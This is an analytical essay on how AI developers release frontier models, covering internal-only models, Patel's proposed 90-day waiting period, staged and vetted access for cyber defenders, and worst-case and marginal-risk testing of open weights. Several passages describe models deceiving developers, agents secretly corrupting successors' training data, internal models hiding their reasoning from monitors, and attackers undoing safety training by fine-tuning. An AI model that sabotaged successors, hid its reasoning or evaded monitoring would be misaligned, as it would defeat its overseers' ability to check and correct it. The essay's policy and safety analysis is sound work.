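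Outside inspectors are another possible remedy. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", which should let them see far more than a customer could. But the company picked them, and it can limit what they tell the public. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence on the grounds that it might help competitors. Amodei admitted in September that in Anthropic's own risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

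### Should a waiting period start at public release?

Many researchers worry most about internal models when companies use them to build their successors. Each model could help make a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. This has partly begun. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic claimed in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

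In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), published on 2 December, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Companies could still take as long as they liked to prepare safeguards before release.

His main argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building the next one. He reasons that if a company's monitors can't catch the model helping a customer make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. He compares using such a model only inside the company to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because the dog is too dangerous to take to the park.

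Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Before a release, a company has to build classifiers and interfaces, deal with lawyers and train the model for tasks like designing slides, which slows its research. Revenue from customers also matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. Patel, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), cites a leaked investment fund letter according to which roughly a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

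The comparison between public and internal use works better for some dangers than for others. A model that deceives its developers is dangerous in both settings, and more so when it is building its successor. But a model that is honest and obedient might still help a clever stranger make a pathogen, which would make it unsafe to release but fairly safe for trusted researchers to use. Anthropic says it paused general release because of its misuse classifiers. Patel's rule would therefore stop the company from using the affected models in research on their successors, for a reason that may have little to do with whether they would sabotage that research.

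Patel would answer that weak monitoring of customers is a sign of weak monitoring in general. The objection has some merit, because monitoring customers and monitoring a company's own agents may both rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning. Still, a company can log everything its own agents do and investigate many false alarms, which it couldn't do for millions of customers.

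AdamYedidia finds most of the essay convincing but doubts that 90 days of public use without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe to build its successor. Suppose that 100 models out of 1,000 would sabotage their successors. If public use exposes half of them, 50 are left among the 950 that cause no trouble, and the chance that a model in that group would sabotage its successor is about 5%, down from 10%. If public use exposes only ten, 90 are left among 990, and the chance is still about 9%.

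The lower figure seems more likely given one of Patel's concessions. He suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to catch up during the waiting period. Users would then never see how the model behaves when doing that research, which is the task the waiting period is meant to make safer. Public use could still reveal other faults, such as a tendency to lie about completed work.

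The rule would certainly slow companies down, which Patel counts as a benefit. In Lifland's model, a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Patel's version would add the time it takes to prepare each release. But it would give a company a reason to rush that preparation, since its researchers couldn't use the model until 90 days after its public release. A regulator would need the power to stop a release whose safeguards weren't ready. Otherwise, the rule could increase misuse while reducing the risk from internal research.

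Howard's June post contains a stricter proposal, under which the company with the top model couldn't use it for frontier research but everyone else could. He wrote that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition. That isn't quite right, because a competitor could use the top model to build a better one. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he argues that companies that say they do should start with themselves.

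Patel's proposal doesn't require anyone to publish weights. A company could meet it by hosting the model while running classifiers and keeping the power to withdraw it. His argument therefore counts against keeping models internal, but it doesn't help decide between hosting them and releasing their weights.

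## The case for staged release

Supporters of staged release argue that a developer hosting a model can always publish its weights later, but can't recall them once they are published. Many of these supporters want open weights eventually, but they disagree with advocates of open release about how much evidence a developer needs first.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI couldn't have repaired or removed the downloaded copies.

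The risk is also harder to estimate for open weights. Once a model is public, the only safeguard sure to come with it is its safety training. Tse and colleagues point out that attackers can undo this training with a few harmful examples, which they can get the model itself to write. A skilled team needs to do this only once, because it can then publish the altered model for unskilled people to use. So a developer is most likely to misjudge the risk when it publishes weights, and it cannot correct the mistake afterwards.

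### The most open step the evidence supports

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step and letting each release inform the next. The company, led by Mira Murati, published this statement on 31 July, soon after releasing the weights of its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

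The company applies two tests. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on what harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can get hold of it, and what it does once someone removes its guardrails. The second is whether the world is ready for it, which depends on whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built good defensive tools. Inkling was a fairly easy case because the company judged it unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

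A model that fails the second test this year can pass it next year without changing, because software firms may have fixed the flaws it could exploit. Tse and colleagues build the same idea into their thresholds, so a model can be too dangerous to publish in one society but acceptable in a better-prepared one.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need capable models to build defences, but that widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It therefore proposes widening access in stages, each with its own purpose.

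| Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Vetted defenders query the hosted model | Find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the model |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers examine its inner workings | Learn how its safeguards fail and how dangerous it could become |
| The public uses the hosted model under monitoring | Reveal patterns of misuse while the developer can still respond |
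| Anyone downloads the weights | Obtain the full benefits of openness |

Thinking Machines doesn't think staged release has to end in open weights. It thinks hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits, because users can train the model on their own data while the provider keeps its usual controls. The company offers this service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor that stage.

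Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a stricter scheme in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. A developer would have to demonstrate that a model is safe before publishing it. They expect most models to qualify for open release. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release is safe, the developer shouldn't release the model.

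The Biobank comparison has a weakness, which is that a researcher who holds the weights can leak them, and the developer has then made an open release by accident. A sandbox avoids this but gives the researcher less freedom. Engineers have also tried splitting a model, so that users hold some of its layers and the developer keeps the rest on its server. But Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the private portion if it is small, and that the constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down.

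### How vetting works in practice

OpenAI has run the early stages of release in cybersecurity since February 2026, when it started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from someone repairing a system or someone planning to break into it. A filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish between them, so the company also checks who is asking.

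In April, OpenAI began expanding its cyber defence programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify their identity online, and businesses apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria because it didn't think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

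People who pass get a model that refuses less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a user who wants to test a publicly known flaw in web software.

| Access in May 2026 | Intended users | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Declines to write the exploit, but offers a scanner to find affected systems |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but won't attack a live system |
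| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, after stronger checks | Also builds a tool to run the exploit against a live system |

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists who develop exploits or test systems by attacking them. Blue removes the filters around the general model, but the model still refuses the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95%.

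Participants accept conditions in return. OpenAI's terms for businesses restrict use to authorised defensive work by the customer's own staff and forbid sharing or reselling access. The customer must report suspected misuse, and OpenAI can suspend the customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses, with no cap. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key, which makes a stolen password harder to use. OpenAI may limit access for customers whose data it doesn't retain, because it can't see what they do.

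OpenAI is much vaguer about what would trigger the next stage. In May, it expected access to broaden as identity checks, limits on approved use and misuse monitoring improved, but it didn't say how much improvement would be enough. The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went to selected Red customers on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to extend it to the whole tier. The company rates this model's hacking ability as Critical, up from High for the previous one, so each advance in capability can narrow access again.

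None of these steps leads to open weights, but Tse and colleagues describe one release that did. Z.AI first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened hosted access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Their framework sorts models into three zones. Developers publish green-zone models, stage or restrict yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone models.

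Thinking Machines admits that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify each move, what should halt progress, or how to measure the world's readiness. Unless a developer answers these questions in advance, it will rely on whatever evidence it finds persuasive at the time.

### What a wait is worth

A simple example with invented numbers shows when it is better to delay an irreversible step. Suppose a model will be useful for two periods, and has a 0.8 probability of being benign and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Compared with hosting, open weights add 10 to society's benefit in each period if the model is benign and subtract 30 if it is harmful.

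Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period, or 4 in total. The alternative is to host the model for the first period, which adds nothing, and publish in the second unless the wait has shown that the model is harmful. If the wait exposes a share *d* of the harmful cases, this plan is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *d*) × 30 = 2 + 6*d*

| Harmful cases the wait exposes | Expected gain in period two | Expected harm in period two | Value of waiting | Compared with publishing now |
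|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0 | 8 | +4 |
| Half | 8 | 3 | 5 | +1 |
| None | 8 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

The option value is 6*d*, the harm that the developer avoids because it can still decide not to publish. Waiting forgoes the expected value of open weights for that period, which is 2. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it exposes more than a third of the harmful cases.

This result depends on release being irreversible. If the developer could recall the weights, it could publish now, collect 2 in the first period, and withdraw the model if it turned out to be harmful. Assuming the developer learned as much this way as by hosting, that plan would be worth 4 + 6*d*, which is always more than waiting is worth.

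A short delay is easier to justify when the weights will remain useful, or dangerous, for years. Over five periods, publishing now would be worth 10 and waiting for one period would be worth 4 × (2 + 6*d*), so waiting would be better if it exposed more than one-twelfth of the harmful cases.

It is uncertain how much a developer can learn from a hosted stage. People who plan to misuse a model have reason to avoid a service that monitors them, so a lack of observed misuse may only mean that they are waiting until they can download the model. The developer learns more if the stage resembles open release. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights would typically let users choose their training data freely, because it wants to see realistic misuse. But this also makes the stage more dangerous. The developer can also fine-tune the model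 as an attacker would before anyone outside has access, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A public stage is then useful only for what it reveals beyond those tests.

Defenders can make the wait worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing about the model. Suppose they use the first period to repair their systems, so that a harmful model would cause a loss of 15 in the second period instead of 30. Waiting is then worth 8 − 3 = 5, the same as if it had exposed half the harmful cases. This is the reasoning behind Thinking Machines' second test, and it holds only if defenders can use the model during the wait and act on what they find.

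### When a stage never ends

Advocates of open release suspect that a temporary restriction will become permanent. A company that earns money from hosting a model has little reason to hurry to make it free to download, and no one can hold the company to a condition it never stated. OpenAI introduced three successive cyber models in April, May and August, but none of the announcements gave a date or a condition for offering them to everyone.

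In the example, a wait that exposes half of the harmful cases is worth 5 if the developer publishes after finding nothing wrong. If there is a 30% chance that the developer keeps hosting the model anyway, the wait is worth only 3.5, less than the 4 from publishing now. Waiting is better only if that chance is below 20%. Supporters of staging therefore have to trust the developer to publish if it finds nothing wrong, as well as to hold back if it finds a problem.

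Some proposals rule out the last step, open release, for certain models. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some models may become too capable to release safely at any tier, leaving most of the world without access to them, and calls this responsible governance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and would never allow open weights for models in its highest tier. Both state these limits openly, but someone who supports staging as a route to openness can't assume that such schemes provide one.

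A developer could reduce the suspicion by announcing a date and publishing the model then unless it fails a stated test. The developer could still stop the release, but would have to explain why. Moonshot's countdown for Kimi K3 gave a date but no test, and OpenAI's programme has so far included neither.

### Who gets through the door

Vetting also determines which defenders get help first. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start but objects that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects those companies depend on have no comparable budgets. When equivalent models become widely available, attackers can use them against software whose volunteer maintainers had no early access.

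OpenAI has tried to meet this objection with money and free tools. It committed $10 million in credits when the programme began, and now advertises $1 billion for defenders on its *Daybreak* page. By April, more than 1,000 open-source projects had received free security scanning. These offers make the work affordable, but a maintainer still has to pass the checks to use the most capable models, and a small business may hesitate to accept unlimited liability. Objective criteria also don't remove every bias. An identity check is harder for a researcher who works under a pseudonym than for an established company, even if both do equally good work.

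This objection is a good reason to admit more maintainers sooner, but a weaker reason to abandon vetting. Without vetting, OpenAI would have to give everyone, including attackers, the permissive model or give everyone the restricted one. Under the second choice, small projects would be no better off and large ones would lose the permissive model. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were already struggling with high refusal rates.

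### If someone else publishes first

Holding back a model's weights achieves little if a competitor publishes equivalent ones. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues contrasted Anthropic's Opus 4 with DeepSeek's R1. Opus 4 was a hosted model that Anthropic had flagged as potentially high-risk for weapons of mass destruction. R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download its weights. Those benchmarks didn't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so the two models may not have been equally risky, but the contrast shows that one company can publish the kind of model another restricts.

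Staging also seems to be uncommon among developers of open models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of staged deployment as a safety measure. Some developers may have staged their releases without documenting it, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that competitive and geopolitical pressures discourage any single developer from showing restraint.

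The competitor's effect on the example depends on when it publishes an equivalent model. If it publishes immediately, waiting makes no difference to society, though the developer may lose customers. The worst case for staging is a competitor that publishes just as the wait ends. Society has then gone without open weights during the wait, and what the developer has learned comes too late to prevent the harm. Waiting is worth 2 in that case, compared with 4 for publishing at the start.

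Suppose waiting would expose half of the harmful cases and the chance of such a competitor is *q*. Waiting is then worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*, so it beats publishing now only if *q* is below one-third. If waiting would expose every harmful case, that threshold rises to two-thirds. The faster a developer learns, the higher the chance of competition at which waiting is still the better choice.

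Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to agree on common thresholds, so that when one company holds back a model, another doesn't release one instead. Without such an agreement, a developer's reason to stage its release is strongest when it has a long lead and weakens as its rivals get closer to publishing.

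## How much risk a release adds to what is already available

Once a rival has published a model's weights, holding back another model is pointless only if the published one already gives attackers about the same help. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors proposed checking this by estimating a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available.

They were partly reacting to studies that lacked this comparison. Their summary, Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), describes one from October 2023, in which MIT researchers examined what someone could learn from an open model about making a pandemic pathogen. The researchers recommended preventing the spread of model weights, but they hadn't checked how much of the same information was on the web. OpenAI and the research institute RAND later ran studies that included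 the comparison. Neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out how an attack would unfold. Their method can be applied, for example, to phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money.

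1. **Identify the threat and who poses it.** Here it is small-time fraudsters. A state agency would need a separate analysis.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Fraudsters already write phishing emails without the new model, and some of them succeed.
3. **List the existing defences.** Email providers scan messages for signs of fraud, and operating systems warn users about malware.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The comparison covers older tools, such as web search, as well as hosted models.
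5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They might improve a spam filter within weeks, whereas replacing insecure hospital equipment could take years.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** People who disagree can then see where they part.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters send a million emails a month. Filters stop 95% of them, and one in 1,000 of the rest fools someone, so there are 50 victims a month. If an open model makes the emails twice as convincing, there are 100 victims, and the marginal risk is 50. If email providers then improve their filters to stop 97%, the number of victims falls to 60, and the release has added only 10. But if fraudsters could already get equally convincing emails from a hosted chatbot, there were 100 victims before the release, and it adds none. The estimate depends mostly on whether they could, which is why the sixth step matters.

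Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use AI too. For non-consensual deepfakes, they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. They also warned that low marginal risk in 2024 didn't guarantee low risk later. That warning was justified in cybersecurity. By September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this open-weight model significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they work for Anthropic, which sells a hosted alternative.

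*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* observes that many analyses now rely on marginal risk, although shared baselines are hard to establish and the assumed attacker often goes undefined. It proposes describing the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing starts, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance. Without such a description, a developer could find that a model doesn't help trained biologists and conclude that it is safe, when the worry was about novices.

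### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, developers of open models had mostly tested whether the released version refused harmful requests. Those tests reveal little about what an attacker can do after changing the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore recommends testing open-weight models after fine-tuning them as an attacker would.

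Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did this. They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing. Then they trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking, using practice challenges.

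For biology, they compared the result with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's hosted model o3. For hacking, they compared it only with o3's.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
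| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not tested |

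SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more biology tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The extra training in hacking hardly helped. The model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

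OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but didn't substantially advance the frontier. This finding was one reason it decided to publish the model.

OpenAI probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what other open models offered, because it trained only its own model for harm and so underestimated what an attacker could get from the others. The comparison with o3 may underestimate the added risk. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public couldn't get, as an upper limit on what an attacker might extract from the hosted model by trickery. If o3's safeguards stop some of those attempts, attackers can get less from o3 than the test assumed, and gpt-oss adds more. The other open models are the better baseline for someone who wants help without being monitored, and gpt-oss outperformed them on some of the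 biology tests.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six METR considered most urgent. It didn't adopt the sixth, which was to state clearly what results would put a model in its "High" risk category. In biology, "High" means the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI said it had fixed thresholds internally before the tests but didn't share them, so outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the "High" threshold. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

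Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the comparison relies on a "moving target" and that nobody outside the company oversees the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests. The next developer to make such a comparison could include those models in its baseline, even though nobody had publicly tested them in the same way.

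### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and describes three kinds of test. Its own staff checked for a broad range of harms across 17 languages, including requests made through images and audio. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions of the model to find out how dangerous it could become.

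Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling added little risk, and the general benchmarks in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) make that plausible. They compare Inkling with five open-weight models (Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and three hosted models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, beat Inkling on every reasoning and coding test. On a test of working in a computer terminal, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling scored 63.8%.

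General ability is only a rough guide to the ability to do harm, though, and the card gives no scores for the biological and hacking tests. It does give scores for resisting adversarial requests, and Inkling's 78.0% was the highest of the six open-weight models. That resistance may deter a casual user, but readers can infer little from the score about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals. OpenAI published much more of the evidence needed to check its conclusion about gpt-oss.

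Thinking Machines considers a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", because the model might still make an existing capability easier to use. So besides Inkling's test scores, it considered how accessible and customisable the model was, and whether its handling of images and sound created new dangers.

A second release two weeks later shows why accessibility matters. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed version of Inkling-Small can run on one Nvidia B300 chip, whereas Inkling needs four. Yet the smaller model did slightly better on several tests, including two of software engineering. Its release put roughly the same ability within reach of people with a quarter of the hardware, including any criminals who couldn't have run the larger model. A comparison of only the best available scores would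 miss this change.

The company again found no material added risk over what was already available, which by then included Inkling. It has since invited outside researchers to work on the problem. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists worst-case and marginal risk among the quantities researchers still need to learn to estimate.

### How far open models trail in hacking

Another way to estimate what a release adds is to count the months between it and the hosted model it matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. Attacking one of these networks, which has about 20 machines, requires 32 steps and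 would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

AISI found that the open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result for the best open model of the time in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, Lee and Barry measured a longer lag for that model's successor in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), using a hacking index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

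| Measurement | Open-weight model | Hosted model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

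The tests and models differ, so these results don't show that the gap narrowed until July and then widened. Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag at four months in May 2026, up from about three in October 2025.

A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI tested how far models could turn known flaws in the engine behind Chrome into working exploits. GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available points and Claude Mythos Preview 57%, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only two months before GLM-5.2 came out. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If open models take longer to make that jump than they took to make earlier ones, defenders will have more time than the recent lag suggests.

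AISI also compared the cost of a full run on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). A run cost about $85 with either Opus model. At the developers' advertised prices, it cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for roughly half the money. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Cheap repetition helps if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step, and repeated attempts on a real network are likely to attract attention.

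The simulated networks have no staff watching for intruders, and models face no penalty for setting off an alarm. Models would probably do worse on a well-defended network. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its results cover only hacking and can't be used to estimate the lag in biology.

Safeguards are the most important factor in marginal risk that a comparison of capabilities leaves out. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for four months when GLM-5.2 matched it, but Anthropic could monitor its customers and ban them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing an exploit. An open model can therefore trail the frontier and still give some attackers an ability they couldn't previously use. The number of attackers who gain this ability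 depends on what else they could obtain, which differs between a state agency and a lone criminal.

### When small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues identified a weakness in their own approach. A series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if none was a clear step up from the one before. This is often called a ratchet because nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

If each release is 5% riskier than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of 5%, but together they raise the risk by 63%. At 2% per release the total increase is 22%, and at 10% it is 159%. Ten releases may not take long, since developers published at least five notable open-weight models between mid-June and late September 2026. Nobody has shown, though, that each of those was riskier than the one before.

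The steps may also be too small to detect. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their results were uncertain by several percentage points. If one model completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks and the next completes 63%, a tester might reasonably call the difference noise. But that is a relative increase of 5%, and ten such increases in a row would take the score from 60% to 98%.

The hacking ability of open models has grown in a similar way, but in larger steps. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on even an easy simulated network without hints. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32, on average, on AISI's harder simulated network. Kimi K3, whose weights came out six weeks later, reached step 17, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. The best American models reached 28.5. A developer who compared either open model with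 the best hosted models could have said that it added no new ability, yet the models anyone could download had become much better at hacking in a year.

One remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2025, but this ignores the newer models that attackers could use instead. Suppose the original risk was 100, nine releases have raised it to 155, and a tenth would raise it to 163. Measured from the fixed baseline, the tenth model accounts for 63 points of extra risk. But withholding it would prevent only 8 points, because attackers would still have the ninth. Society might give up a very useful model for that small gain.

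This objection is correct for a single developer whose rivals will release their models anyway. It is weaker when the developer's choice influences its rivals, because each release raises the baseline for the next developer. It doesn't apply to a limit that everyone observes. A government cap on risk of 125 would allow the first four releases, which bring the total to 122, but block the fifth, which would raise it to 128. A company that adopted the same cap alone would lose customers, and the risk would still rise.

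Both comparisons are therefore useful, but for different decisions. A developer can use the current baseline to see what its own restraint would achieve, while a government can use a fixed one to see how much total risk has risen and whether it needs to set a limit or pay for better defences. Testing each new model against one from several releases ago would also reveal increases that are too small to notice from one release to the next.

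Total risk doesn't have to rise as developers release more models. If ten releases each add 5% to the risk, and defenders cut it by 5% after each one, it ends slightly lower than it started. This requires people to install new defences about as fast as developers publish new models.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous by leaving harmful material out of its training data. This protection could last longer than training the model to refuse, because an attacker would have to teach the model something it had never learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), whose authors include researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, describes earlier results with this approach as promising.

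How much such a removal reduces risk depends on which model the filtered one is compared with. Suppose a hypothetical developer's previous open model scored 40% on a hacking test and its new one would score 90%. Removing material on cyberattacks lowers the new model's score to 80%, which cancels a fifth of the improvement. The filtered model is somewhat safer than the unfiltered one, but it is still far better at hacking than the model attackers already have.

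Hacking may be a hard case for this method because it relies on programming and reasoning, which developers want their models to be good at. Thinking Machines is more interested in removing abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, such as some in biology and chemistry, but considers this an open research question.

OpenAI got a discouraging result when it roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing requests, then compared them on biology tests. OpenAI hadn't cut o4-mini's biology data, but the two models, which have similar general ability, did about equally well. The comparison is weak, since the models differed in other ways and half of a large dataset may be enough to learn from. A developer that removed nearly all of the dangerous material might get a better result.

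Wallace and colleagues suggest the finding may also be mildly reassuring, because if removing the data made little difference, an attacker might not gain much by putting it back. But they didn't test putting it back, and they list this omission among the ways their study could have underestimated the worst case.

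## Whom a restriction delays

When a developer withholds a model, some people wait much longer than others for something equivalent. An intelligence service may be able to steal the weights or train a copy on the model's answers. A volunteer who maintains a widely used software library can do neither, and must wait for someone to publish a comparable model. Commey built his welfare model around this difference. If attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, a restriction delays defenders for longer than it delays the attackers it was aimed at.

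### Three groups and four policies

Users of a frontier model can be divided into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, look for a substitute when a developer withholds the model. Opportunistic adversaries don't, but their numbers grow as access gets cheaper. Distributed defenders are the many independent maintainers and organisations that each protect part of the world's software.

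The developer chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, it hosts the model or admits only approved users. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and everyone else gets the weights after a time τ. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter many opportunistic adversaries.

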